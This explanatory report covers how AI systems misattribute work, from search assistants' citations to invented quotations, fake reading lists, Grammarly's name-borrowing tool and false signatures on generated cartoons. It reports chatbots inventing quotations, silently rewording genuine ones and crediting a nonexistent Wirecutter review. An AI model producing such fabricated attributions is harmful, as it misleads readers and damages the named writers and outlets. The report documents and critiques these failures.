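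The excerpts show that deals do not guarantee correct credit, but ten per publisher are too few to establish whether deals help on average. Mark Howard, *Time*'s chief operating officer, told CJR that the AI companies intended to represent its content accurately but had not promised to be right every time.

Few people use an assistant to identify an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once. The test is a fair measure of whether an assistant can find an original that a search engine finds easily. It doesn't measure how well the links support an ordinary answer, which usually makes several claims.

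### Does the source support the sentence?

Citation support means that a cited source says what the answer cites it for. A checker can apply the "According to *P*, *s*" test from Rashkin and colleagues to each statement and its linked page. Two measures summarise the results:

- **Citation precision** is the share of links that support the statement they are attached to.
- **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their links fully support.

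Suppose an assistant gives this answer about bus fares in an imaginary city.

| Statement | Linked page | Does the page support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to raise bus fares. | Local newspaper | Yes |
| | Copy of the newspaper's story on another site | Yes |
| A ticket will cost $3 from March. | Local newspaper | Yes |
| Bus use fell by 8% last year. | Transport agency | No, the page is about trains |
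| The mayor opposed the increase. | None | No link to check |
| Students will keep their discount. | Council website | No, the link is broken |

Three of the five links support their statements, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. Only two of the five statements have support, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. Deleting the two bad links would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 40%. An assistant that cites very little can therefore have high precision even when most of its answer has no support.

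Neither measure detects lost credit. If every link to the newspaper led to the copy instead, both scores would stay the same.

Journalists in the EBU study judged whether the sources supported the claims in each answer, but the study did not calculate precision and recall. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers.

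They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had the highest rate of sourcing problems, at 72%, followed by ChatGPT at 24% and Copilot and Perplexity at 15% each. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18%.

The sourcing category covered more than whether citations supported the answers, because it also included answers with no sources and answers with vague claims about where information came from. The ratings involved judgement, and the journalists were assessing how AI products treated their own employers' work.

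The clearest evidence of change over time comes from the BBC, which had run an earlier round of the study. Between the two rounds, the share of answers to the BBC with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. This is a real improvement within months, though the figures cover accuracy, context and other problems as well as sourcing. The 31% and the Tow Center's 60% are not comparable, because identifying an excerpt and answering a news question are different tasks.

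### A source that agrees is not always the source used

A reader can check a claim against any page that agrees with it, but fair credit also requires that the answer came from the cited page. An assistant could take a figure from the *Toronto Star*, or recall it from training, and then link to a CBC page with the same figure. The CBC page would support the claim even though it contributed nothing to the answer.

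Developers could test whether a model used a page by changing a detail in it, or by removing the page from the material they give the model, and then asking the question again. If the answer changes to match the altered detail, the model was probably using that page. Removing the page is less informative, since the model may find the same fact on another one.

Because outsiders usually can't control which pages a commercial assistant retrieves, they can look in its answers for facts that first appeared in a particular article. Bridgman and Owen did this with 140 articles from seven Canadian outlets, listing five to eight distinctive facts in each, such as an interviewee's name or a dollar amount. The articles were all from February 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models had to find the reporting through search.

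The researchers tested the cheaper models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with web search on. They asked three kinds of question about each article: a general one about the topic, one containing specific facts from the article, and one that named the outlet or gave the headline. They asked each version with and without the words "Please cite your sources" and collected 3,360 answers in total.

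When the question was general and didn't ask for sources, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site and 28% named a Canadian outlet in the text. The models named the outlet that published the article in only 1% to 16% of answers. However, the share of answers that covered some of the article's distinctive reporting ranged from 54% for ChatGPT to 81% for Gemini. Most of these answers partly paraphrased it. Only 1.6% of all answers reproduced the article word for word.

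How Gemini and ChatGPT rank against each other also depends on whether an audit counts links or names. Gemini linked to Canadian news sites the most, at 69%, but named a Canadian outlet in only 2% of its answers. ChatGPT linked the least, at 29%, but named a Canadian outlet in 54%.

The table compares the general question with the one that named the outlet and asked for sources.

| Model | Linked to a Canadian news site, general question | Linked to a Canadian news site, outlet named and sources requested | Named the outlet, outlet named and sources requested |
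|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 66% | 64% | 97% |
| Gemini | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 29% | 59% | 86% |
| Grok | 45% | 91% | 74% |

Bridgman and Owen conclude that naming sources is technically possible and that leaving them out is a design choice. The last column is weak evidence for this because the question already named the outlet, so a model could score well by repeating the name even if it had used a different page. The links are better evidence that a question's wording can change how a model credits its sources. ChatGPT and Grok linked about twice as often under the second wording, while Claude and Gemini barely changed.

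The 1% to 16% range shows that models seldom credit the originating outlet, but not that they concealed their source each time. Several outlets may cover the same event, and an answer based on CBC's story need not name the *Toronto Star*.

The researchers also asked the models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. The models showed at least partial knowledge in 74% of answers about events before their training cutoff, and gave no source in 92% of those answers. A model that recalls a story may have learned it from a newspaper, a wire service, Wikipedia or all of them, so it may be unable to identify which to credit. Retrieval avoids some of this uncertainty, because the system can record which pages it gave the model.

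### What publishers lose and how companies reply

Publishers say they lose readers, revenue and trust. The EBU cites a *Financial Times* statement that traffic from search had fallen by 25% to 30%. The New York Times alleges that Perplexity's answers take subscription, advertising and licensing income, as well as the commissions it earns when readers buy products it recommends. The newspaper also cites an estimate by TollBit that AI bots send 95.7% less referral traffic than Google search does. TollBit sells publishers tools for controlling crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

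None of these figures measures the cost of wrong credit alone. Even when a summary names and links to the right newspaper, the reader may have no reason to open the article. Correct attribution would restore recognition and perhaps some visits, but it wouldn't replace all the income that publishers say they are losing.

When a search assistant credits its own error to a news outlet, people may trust the outlet less for a mistake it didn't make and can't correct. In research for the BBC, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

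OpenAI told CJR that it helps people find good journalism through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution", and that it had worked with partners to improve citations. Microsoft said it respects robots.txt. Neither addressed the specific findings, and the other companies did not respond.

Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, has said that the product's core principle is to "only say what you can cite". Perplexity argues in its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motions to Dismiss* (2026) that it gives people access to facts that nobody owns, with links to the original sources. The links help publishers only if they do lead to the originals.

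### Invented statements under a newspaper's name

If an assistant reproduces a newspaper's article, the newspaper can sue for copyright infringement. Copyright law is of little use if the assistant invents a statement and credits it to the newspaper, because the assistant may not have copied any text. The Times therefore made claims under both trademark and copyright law when it sued Perplexity in a New York federal court in December 2025.

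The New York Times gives an example involving Wirecutter, its product review site. Someone asked Perplexity which features Wirecutter liked about the Boppy lounger, which its maker had recalled after infant deaths. Perplexity replied that Wirecutter had praised the lounger, but Wirecutter had never reviewed it, and none of the cited sources led to a Wirecutter review. The question assumed a favourable review, which probably made the error more likely, but a parent could easily ask the same thing.

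The Times makes three trademark claims over such answers:

- **Trademark infringement:** Perplexity uses the Times's registered names in a way that may confuse people about whether the Times published or approved the text.
- **False designation of origin:** Perplexity misleads people about where the text came from.
- **Dilution:** Inaccurate text beside a famous name weakens the name or harms its reputation.

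Perplexity's reply relies partly on nominative fair use. This rule lets a company use another company's trademark if it needs the name to identify the other's product, uses no more of the mark than necessary, and does not suggest endorsement. Perplexity says a small "nytimes" link beside information from a Times article is a classic example.

This is a strong defence of accurate attribution, and publishers want assistants to name them. It doesn't fit the Wirecutter example well, because there was no review to credit.

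Perplexity also says that the complaint gives no example of invented text credited to *The New York Times* itself, only to Wirecutter and The Athletic, the Times's sports publication. It argues that those two names are not famous enough for a dilution claim, which requires recognition by the general public across the United States. It adds that the Times has not shown Perplexity using any of the names to advertise its products. The Times filed an amended complaint in March 2026 that added the companies behind Wirecutter and The Athletic as plaintiffs.

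Each side can rely on earlier rulings from the same court. According to Perplexity, a judge allowed publishers' trademark claims against the AI company Cohere to proceed in November 2025. Perplexity argues that case is different because Cohere had displayed the publishers' trademarks while promoting its products.

A month later, Judge Sidney Stein ruled on similar claims by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI. According to Barry Sookman's blog (2025), the ruling confirms that a dilution claim can survive an early challenge when a famous name appears on AI output that contains none of the owner's content. But Perplexity notes that Stein found the claims of fame insufficient for six Ziff Davis names, including CNET and PCMag, which could weaken the dilution claims for Wirecutter and The Athletic. At this stage judges assume the facts alleged are true, so neither ruling decides whether an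 AI company broke trademark law.

In April 2026, Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims and some of the copyright claims. In May, the Times and the *Chicago Tribune*, which has its own suit, urged the judge to reject the request. That is the latest step listed in Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), and no ruling on it appears to have been reported.

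Another case could settle the question first. Britannica (2025) also accuses Perplexity of displaying invented text beside Britannica's trademarks, and the law firm Knobbe Martens reports that CNN's 2026 suit against Perplexity includes trademark claims too.

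## Invented quotations, books and endorsements under real people's names

A newspaper can sue over invented text that carries its name because it owns a trademark, but most writers have never registered their names as trademarks. Text that chatbots invent under a writer's name can also be hard to spot, because a model trained on a journalist's columns can write a sentence on the right subject in roughly the right tone. An editor who checks only whether the words sound like that journalist will often accept them.

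The name also changes how readers treat the sentence. Anyone might think that language models have no morals of their own, but under a well-known technology reporter's name, that remark looks like a judgement based on years of reporting. Readers also take quotation marks to mean that somebody has a record of the exact words. This explanation is based on individual cases, not experiments, but it fits them well.

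### How a paraphrase gets quotation marks

A language model may misquote a source even when a user asks it to copy a passage. *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room* describes how Steven Rosenbaum, a media entrepreneur, would give ChatGPT a transcript and ask for five good quotes. Too often, some of them were not in the transcript.

In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published quotations that it attributed to a blog post by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer. Techdirt reprints Shambaugh's statement that they "were not written by me, never existed". Ars Technica retracted the article, and its editor, Ken Fisher, called the episode "a serious failure of our standards", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The reporter, Benj Edwards, accepted the blame and said he had pasted the post into ChatGPT and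 ended up with a paraphrase. Ars Technica later dismissed him.

One article attributed an invented quotation to Pierre Poilievre, a Canadian politician. Its editor's note describes the words as a summary of his views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation". A checker who asked only whether Poilievre held those views might have approved the quotation. Searching his speeches for the exact words would have exposed the error.

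False quotations can also enter a text during revision. If a writer asks a model to smooth a paragraph, the model may also reword a genuine quotation inside it. The footnote stays the same, so the altered words still appear to come from the cited source.

### The quotations in *The Future of Truth*

Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth came out on 12 May 2026, with a foreword by the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Five days later, Benjamin Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, called to ask him for the source of one quotation, which the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Rosenbaum (2026) recalls in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that the story was on the newspaper's front page two days after the call.

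The Times found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the parts of the book it reviewed. The table lists four of the people affected, as described in the Miami Herald's syndicated copy of the story, *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*.

| Person quoted | What the book printed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A passage comparing a language model to a mirror | Swisher never said it |
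| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotations from her book *How Emotions Are Made* | Neither is in her book |
| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | A quotation from her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | The words are hers, but come from a 2023 radio interview |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | A two-part quotation about efforts to undermine truth | The first part is accurate, but he did not say the second verbatim |

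McIntyre told the newspaper the ideas in the quotations it had flagged were "concordant with my work". Barrett said the quotations attributed to her were wrong as well as invented, and that she would never describe emotions as reactions to truth. An editor who is not a psychologist could easily find both sets of quotations equally convincing.

The four cases also need different checks. Searching the cited book shows that Barrett's quotations are invented, but the same search would make Broussard's genuine quotation look invented too. The quickest check for Swisher was to ask her, and she answered by text message.

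Rosenbaum's essay gives a final count of 26 quotations that failed scrutiny, in a book with more than 400 citations. Harbinger (2026), in *Steven Rosenbaum*, puts the number at about 20 and says that about 30 people who worked on the book missed them. The book had gone through five rounds of editing. According to Rosenbaum, obvious errors such as dead links and false DOIs were easy to catch, but some that "read cleanly" survived. Checking for broken links does not catch these more convincing errors.

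Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026) suggests that nobody checked everything because checking would have taken about as long as researching the book from scratch. This seems too pessimistic for the quotations alone. Checking 400 citations at five minutes each would take about 33 hours, and Rosenbaum worked on the book for four years. Some would take much longer, but a quotation that nobody can trace is a good candidate for removal.

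### Who is to blame for a false quotation?

When the Times published its story, Rosenbaum took "full responsibility". He had disclosed in the acknowledgements that he used ChatGPT and Claude, and said this did not excuse the errors. In his October essay he again accepts that he should have caught them, but also writes that the AI "felt it knew better" and "fixed" some quotations. He asks whether hallucinations are part of AI companies' business model.

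Plagiarism Today replies that an author who takes the credit for a book also carries its risks, just as one who hires a ghostwriter does, and that anyone who sued over a false quotation would sue Rosenbaum and his publisher, not OpenAI or Anthropic. This is the better view of who had to check the text. The chatbots' behaviour is still unacceptable, because a tool that rewords quotations without warning is a poor editing tool.

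Rosenbaum says he used AI to refine language, and a model asked to refine a passage may also have reworded the quotations in it. That would explain McIntyre's half-genuine quotation better than Barrett's, which may have had no original. Without the chat records, outsiders can't establish which chatbot produced which quotation, or at what stage.

Rosenbaum makes a related mistake in his essay. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed its reply. The words may well be ChatGPT's, but a chatbot's answer is not a statement of its developer's position.

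Rosenbaum suffered the clearest harm. Organisers cancelled events, a podcast dropped a recorded interview, and he paid for a page-by-page correction before publishing a revised edition. Swisher complained that the invented passage made her sound stiff, and Barrett had to disown claims she considers false. Neither reported losing money or work, and nobody has measured how many readers still believe the quotations.

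Other publishers have struggled to establish how AI text got into a book. In March 2026, Hachette withdrew a horror novel after readers accused its author of using AI. The author denied using it and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, according to Northeastern Global News' *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026).

### A reading list of books that did not exist

On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. The list credited Isabel Allende with a novel called *Tidewater Dreams* and Andy Weir, the author of *The Martian*, with *The Last Algorithm*, about a programmer who discovers a conscious AI. Both descriptions suit the writers named, since Allende often writes about families and magic, and Weir about people who solve technical problems.

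The five real books included Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine* (1957) and Ian McEwan's *Atonement* (2001), and the newest was from 2012. The list attributed all ten invented books to contemporary novelists. This fits the finding that language models do worse when users ask for recent work, although one list is too little evidence to test it.

Searching for the titles alone would not have caught every error. The list credited *Hurricane Season* to Brit Bennett and *Migrations* to Maggie O'Farrell, but the real novels with those titles are by Fernanda Melchor and Charlotte McConaghy, respectively. The list described different plots, so its books were probably invented and happened to share titles with real ones, though a bookseller could still have ordered the wrong novel.

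The writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted he had used a chatbot and had not checked its output. He had produced the supplement for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also distributed it. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had neither written nor approved it. Each organisation seems to have relied on an earlier one to check the list, and readers saw only the newspaper's name.

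The supplement also quoted experts whom reporters could not trace. One article on hammocks cited a 2023 paper by "Dr. Jennifer Campos", supposedly a professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado. Invented experts like this do not take credit from a particular person, but they misuse the reputation of a real university. They are also less likely to draw a complaint that exposes them than a false quotation attributed to someone like Swisher.

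A few months later, *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed articles by a freelancer using the name Margaux Blanchard, after an editor at another publication became suspicious of a pitch. *Wired*'s article quoted people who did not appear to exist. A chatbot may have invented them, but somebody chose to submit the work under a false identity, so this case involved deception and not merely a failure to check.

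### Requests at the library desk

People who believe an invented book is real may ask a librarian to find it. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told *Scientific American* in 2025 that ChatGPT had generated about 15% of the reference questions the library received by email. Some cited books or archival documents that did not exist. Falls said staff find it much harder to prove that a unique document does not exist. An archive may hold boxes that nobody has listed in detail, whereas a published book should appear in a catalogue.

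The archive of the International Committee of the Red Cross has also warned researchers that AI tools invent references to its holdings. These are credible reports from people who handle the requests, but the 15% is one librarian's estimate, not a count of invented works. No survey seems to have measured how many hours libraries lose this way. Some readers trust the chatbot over the librarian and may conclude that the library is hiding the document or didn't look properly.

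### Writing advice under borrowed names

In August 2025, Grammarly, a widely used writing assistant, began offering paying customers a tool called Expert Review. It generated comments on their drafts and put the names of real writers and scholars beside the comments, including Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the journalist Kara Swisher. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* also mentions Steven Pinker and less famous academics. None of them appear to have given permission.

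Chatbots usually invent quotations by mistake, but the developers of Expert Review designed it to attach people's names to generated advice. Better recall or a better search tool would not have solved the problem, because the people named had given no advice.

The investigative journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in a New York federal court on 11 March 2026. Her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes what a user saw. Grammarly first said it was "finding experts to review your piece", then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Her name appeared next to passages in the draft, with comments such as "Lead with personal stake". Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by her, and a button inserted an example into the text.

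"Inspired" suggests that the comments were not Angwin's own words, but "finding experts to review your piece" suggests that she had looked at the draft. Users may have understood the tool in different ways, and the complaint includes no survey of what they believed.

Angwin's central claim concerns the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. Under the California rule that the complaint sets out, she must show four things:

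- Superhuman used her identity.
- It did so to its own advantage.
- She did not consent.
- She suffered an injury.

Angwin also relies on California and New York laws against using people's names for commercial purposes without their consent, which apply whether or not the advice is bad or false. She argues that Superhuman unjustly profited, and wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without permission, a group she estimates to be at least hundreds of people. The New York law protects living people, but the tool also used the names of dead people such as Carl Sagan (Engadget, *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers*, 2026).

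The right of publicity would probably be less useful to the people Rosenbaum misquoted than to those whose names Grammarly used. Grammarly sold a service that included the names as a feature, while Rosenbaum quoted people in a book of commentary, which the law generally treats more leniently.

Angwin says that she lost control of her name and was not paid for its use. She also said that the edits under her name "were making the sentences worse, more complex", according to LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* (2026). The complaint suggests that a student who got a bad grade after taking the advice might blame her, which is possible, but it gives no example.

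Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the tool was meant to help users discover influential perspectives and help experts build relationships with their fans, though experts could hardly do that without knowing they were taking part. Superhuman apologised and disabled the tool while it reconsidered the design. According to Times Higher Education, the company called the lawsuit "without merit" and said few people had used the tool, which it had withdrawn before Angwin sued. Low use might reduce any damages, but the experts still had not consented.

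The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl. In June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed only the original filing, and no ruling or settlement appears to have been reported since.

### Books and songs sold under someone else's name

Some sellers use AI to produce a work, such as a book or song, and then publish it under a real person's name to attract buyers. The seller supplies the false credit, and the model may have made no attribution error. People sold forgeries long before language models existed, but AI makes them much cheaper to produce.

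In August 2023, Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, found several books on Amazon under her name that she had not written. She judged from the prose that AI had produced them. Goodreads, a book review site that Amazon owns, had added them to her author profile. When Friedman complained, Amazon asked for the registration number of a trademark in her name. She had none, and Amazon removed the books only after she wrote about them publicly.

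The following month, Amazon limited new self-published titles to three per author account per day. The limit slows sellers who upload books in bulk, but it would not stop someone from publishing a single false book under Friedman's name. Amazon also requires publishers to tell it, but not shoppers, about AI-generated content, though a seller who lies about the author can also lie about using AI.

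Musicians face a similar problem because distributors send songs to streaming services under an artist's name, and the services may add them to that artist's existing profile. In July 2025, a song that appeared to be AI-generated turned up on the Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a country singer who died in 1989. The English folk singer Emily Portman learned of a new album she had not made when a fan congratulated her on it. Spotify took about three weeks to remove it from her profile.

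A song can end up on the wrong profile without fraud when a distributor confuses two musicians who share a name. Portman's case is hard to explain that way, because the album imitated her style and credited her as its writer.

In September 2025, Spotify announced that it would remove songs that imitate an artist's voice without permission. It also said that artists could report a song before its release if it was wrongly assigned to their profile. Reporting a song early helps artists who know that a release is coming, but Foley depends on a record label to watch his page, and many dead or little-known musicians have nobody to watch theirs.

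Royalties from a fake album go to whoever uploaded it, and some of its listeners might otherwise have played the artist's real songs. But neither Portman's case nor Friedman's includes figures for lost income, and the people who complain publicly are a small and unrepresentative group. Friedman worried more that readers would buy a bad book and think she had written it.

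## Images: artists' names, styles and signatures

Pictures circulate online without captions, and a signature may be missing or illegible. If someone uploads a picture to a chatbot to find out who made it, the chatbot may name the wrong artist. Image generators can also produce new pictures that people then credit to an artist who had nothing to do with them.

### Asking a model who painted a picture

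In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested six models that accept images as well as text. Five were small models that anyone can download, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The test used 39,530 paintings by 128 artists from the online collection WikiArt.

Free-form answers are hard to score automatically, so the researchers asked each model whether the picture was "a real painting from" a named artist, yes or no. They asked once with the right artist and once with another artist picked at random. They rescaled the accuracy on each question so that pure guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1:

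C = (percentage correct − 50) / 50

Three image generators also imitated every painting, and the right answer for these imitations is always "no". Each generator received GPT-4.1-mini's description of the original and an instruction to make something that closely resembled the artist's work but was not an exact copy.

The scores are easy to misread, as three imaginary models show.

| Model's habit | Real painting, right artist | Real painting, wrong artist | Average for real paintings | AI imitations |
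|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always says no | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always answers correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best models on real paintings, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, scored above 0.4 on both questions, so they were right more than 70% of the time. Mistral's Pixtral tended to accept whatever name was in the question, while GPT-4.1-mini tended to reject every name, including the right one. GPT-4.1-mini also rejected more than 95% of the imitations made with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, but a model that rejects nearly everything would do that even if it couldn't spot a fake. Llama's result is better evidence of that ability, because the model accepted many genuine paintings and still rejected most of the imitations. The models accepted imitations from the other two generators, Flux and F-Lite, much less often.

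Fame did not help the models with artists the way it does with papers and books. The models did best on the Japanese printmaker Utagawa Kuniyoshi, with an average score above 0.8, and worst on M. C. Escher, at almost 0. Vincent van Gogh and Salvador Dalí were both in the bottom ten. No model accepted the *Mona Lisa* as a real Leonardo.

The models had probably learned to link the *Mona Lisa* to Leonardo despite this result. Escher, Dalí and Leonardo all ranked near the bottom for real paintings and near the top for Stable Diffusion's imitations, as expected if models tend to say no when the question includes a very famous name. The word "real" in the question may have encouraged this, since nearly every picture of the *Mona Lisa* online is a reproduction. Asking "Who painted this?" would show whether the models can identify the artist, and Fu and colleagues suggest open questions as a next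 step. All 128 artists are well established, so the test provides little evidence about living illustrators or obscure painters. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

Open questions could still be harder in other ways. *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history knowledge, found that models that score above 94% on multiple-choice questions can score below 25% when they have to complete a text themselves. GPT-4o similarly had difficulty recalling author lists that it could recognise.

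Fu and colleagues worry more about websites that label whole collections automatically than about individual users. One careless project could publish thousands of wrong attributions, and other sites could then copy them.

### How captions tie a name to a style

Stable Diffusion starts with random visual noise and removes it step by step, guided at each step by the user's prompt, until a picture appears. According to the High Court of England and Wales in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the network learned to do this from enormous numbers of captioned images collected from the web and does not store them.

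Captions connect names to styles. If "Van Gogh" appears beside thousands of pictures with thick, swirling brushstrokes, the network learns to produce those strokes when a prompt contains the name. The association can be crude, so that the name stands for the artist's most famous pictures. Fu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion often added the swirls of *The Starry Night* to imitations of van Gogh paintings that had none, and put clocks into some of its imitations of Dalí.

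Users learn by trial and error which words improve a picture. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (2024), a study of prompts, takes its title from a phrase that people added hoping for a more polished result. An artist's name is especially useful because it can replace a long description of colours, lighting and composition.

### Greg Rutkowski's name

Greg Rutkowski is a digital artist who paints fantasy scenes for games such as Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* reports that, soon after Stable Diffusion's release in 2022, users had put his name in about 93,000 prompts. The count came from Lexica, a website that tracked more than ten million of the generator's images and prompts. Picasso, Leonardo and Michelangelo had each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer.

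Rutkowski first thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name to see whether a piece he had worked on was out, and found pictures with his name attached that he had not made.

An AI-generated image can be misattributed to an artist without anyone lying. A user who writes "a dragon over a castle, by Greg Rutkowski" is instructing the generator, but if the user posts the picture with its prompt, the same words look like a credit. A search engine that matches names to text near images will then show the picture to people looking for Rutkowski. If a company later collects the picture and its caption as training data, a generator trained on them would learn "Rutkowski" partly from imitations.

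PC Gamer's *Popular fantasy artist claims AI has ripped him off more than Picasso* reports his later complaint that the copies were burying his originals and harming his career. The prompt count makes the first claim plausible, but it doesn't measure how many people mistook an imitation for his work or how many commissions he lost.

### What a style score measures

To study imitation on a large scale, researchers need a way to measure how alike two styles are. *DiffSim* (2024) notes that style usually means the global characteristics of an artist's work, such as colour, brushwork, composition and perspective. One early method, by Leon Gatys and colleagues, uses a neural network that detects visual features at each point in a picture. If *F*ᵢₖ is the strength of feature *i* at point *k*, the method calculates

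*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ *F*ⱼₖ

for every pair of features *i* and *j*. The result is large when the two features tend to occur together, as curved strokes and deep blue do in *The Starry Night*. Adding up all the points discards where in the picture they occur, so two paintings of different subjects can still have similar values.

*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a network trained to compare the styles of images. Many image-recognition systems learn to ignore style, because they need to recognise a dog in both a photograph and a watercolour. The researchers therefore collected images labelled with the artists who made them, and trained their network to place images with the same label close together and other images further apart. It matched styles better than earlier methods on standard test collections. The researchers then used it to examine which artists' styles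 Stable Diffusion replicates.

Such a score can show that a generated dragon is closer to Rutkowski's paintings than to those of every other artist in the collection, but not where the resemblance came from. Rutkowski draws on classical painting, so the dragon and his work may both resemble something older. The generator may also have learned the style from his imitators. If the true source is an illustrator missing from the collection, the closest match will be some other artist.

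Art historians have a similar problem with Rembrandt, who encouraged his students to paint like him and signed inconsistently. Fu and colleagues recount how the Rembrandt Research Project, which could not rely on style alone, combined expert judgement with archives, X-rays and tree-ring dating, and moved many paintings into or out of his accepted work.

A better test of the name's influence on a generator is to prompt it for the same scene with and without "Greg Rutkowski" and compare the scores. Showing that the model learned the style from his own paintings would take a more expensive experiment, such as training a second model without them.

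### Signatures on pictures the artist never drew

Image generators learn signatures as part of the picture. If many paintings in the training data have a scrawl in the bottom corner, a generator learns that paintings of this kind have one. The names differ from painting to painting, so the result is often an unreadable mark that looks like handwriting. A garbled signature is therefore a sign that the training data included signed pictures, but not that the generator copied one of them and distorted the name.

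A more specific request can produce a readable name. In October 2026, Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab reported that ChatGPT was adding real cartoonists' signatures to fake *New Yorker* cartoons. According to PCWPlus' *Az OpenAI egyszerűen nem találja a választ a ChatGPT plagizálására*, he documented this for more than a dozen professionals and reproduced it in tests, and the artists had not given permission or been paid. May's (2026) *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* shows a cartoon of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, signed "BLOPER", the signature of cartoonist Brendan Loper.

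These signatures probably appear because relatively few people draw for The New Yorker, each signs almost the same way every time, and current generators can write legible letters. Some of the pictures also resembled published cartoons in both content and style, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026). A picture could therefore reuse one cartoonist's joke without credit and carry another's signature.

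These cases don't establish how often false signatures appear. But a false signature does more damage than a false caption, because it stays in the picture when someone reposts the image. In a report quoted in The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026), Deck calls signatures "more than a byline" now that cartoons so often lose their original context.

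### Getty Images v Stability AI

Watermarks are easier for a generator to learn than signatures. Getty Images, a picture agency, marks the previews on its website with a translucent grey banner showing its name. On photographs, the photographer's name appears below the agency's. The agency's name is the same on millions of images, while the photographers' names vary, so a model is likely to learn the agency's name but not the photographer's.

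On a generated picture, this banner credits Getty as the source of a photograph that does not exist. The newsletter Real Safety gives an example from Getty's evidence, made with a prompt for an "old Donald Trump behind bars in a jail".

Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. It had to drop its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on the remaining claims and found that some watermarks in the generator's output infringed Getty's trade marks. The law firm CMS lists these as isolated, historic examples of the watermark of iStock, a Getty company, and, for version 2.1 of the model, the Getty Images watermark. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the court traced the marks to watermarked training images and held Stability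 responsible, not the users who typed the prompts.

The finding is narrow, and the court rejected the claims based on harm to the reputation of Getty's marks. Experts for both sides agreed that the tests probably exaggerated how often watermarks appear, because the prompts used Getty's own captions, and that later filters had reduced but not eliminated the problem (summarized in Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn*, 2025). The judge also found that the vast majority of users would discard a watermarked picture.

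In a second ruling in December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* points out that Stability could still have asked the Court of Appeal directly, but no such request appears to have been reported. The judge did let Getty appeal on the copyright question of whether a model can be an "infringing copy" of pictures it does not store. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced that hearing in November 2026, and no decision appears to have been reported yet. The appeal should not affect the ruling on watermarks.

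None of this gives photographers a right to credit. The photographer Thomas Barwick took part in the case through his company, but the trade marks belonged to Getty and iStock.

### The right to be named, and the right not to be

Creators' rights to correct attribution are called moral rights. They include the right to be credited for their work and the right not to be credited with work they did not make.

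In the United Kingdom, section 77 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives artists the right to be identified when someone publishes their work commercially or exhibits it in public. Artists must first assert the right, for example in a contract, and it does not cover work made for publication in a newspaper or magazine. A cartoonist may therefore have no statutory right to a credit in the magazine that commissioned the cartoon.

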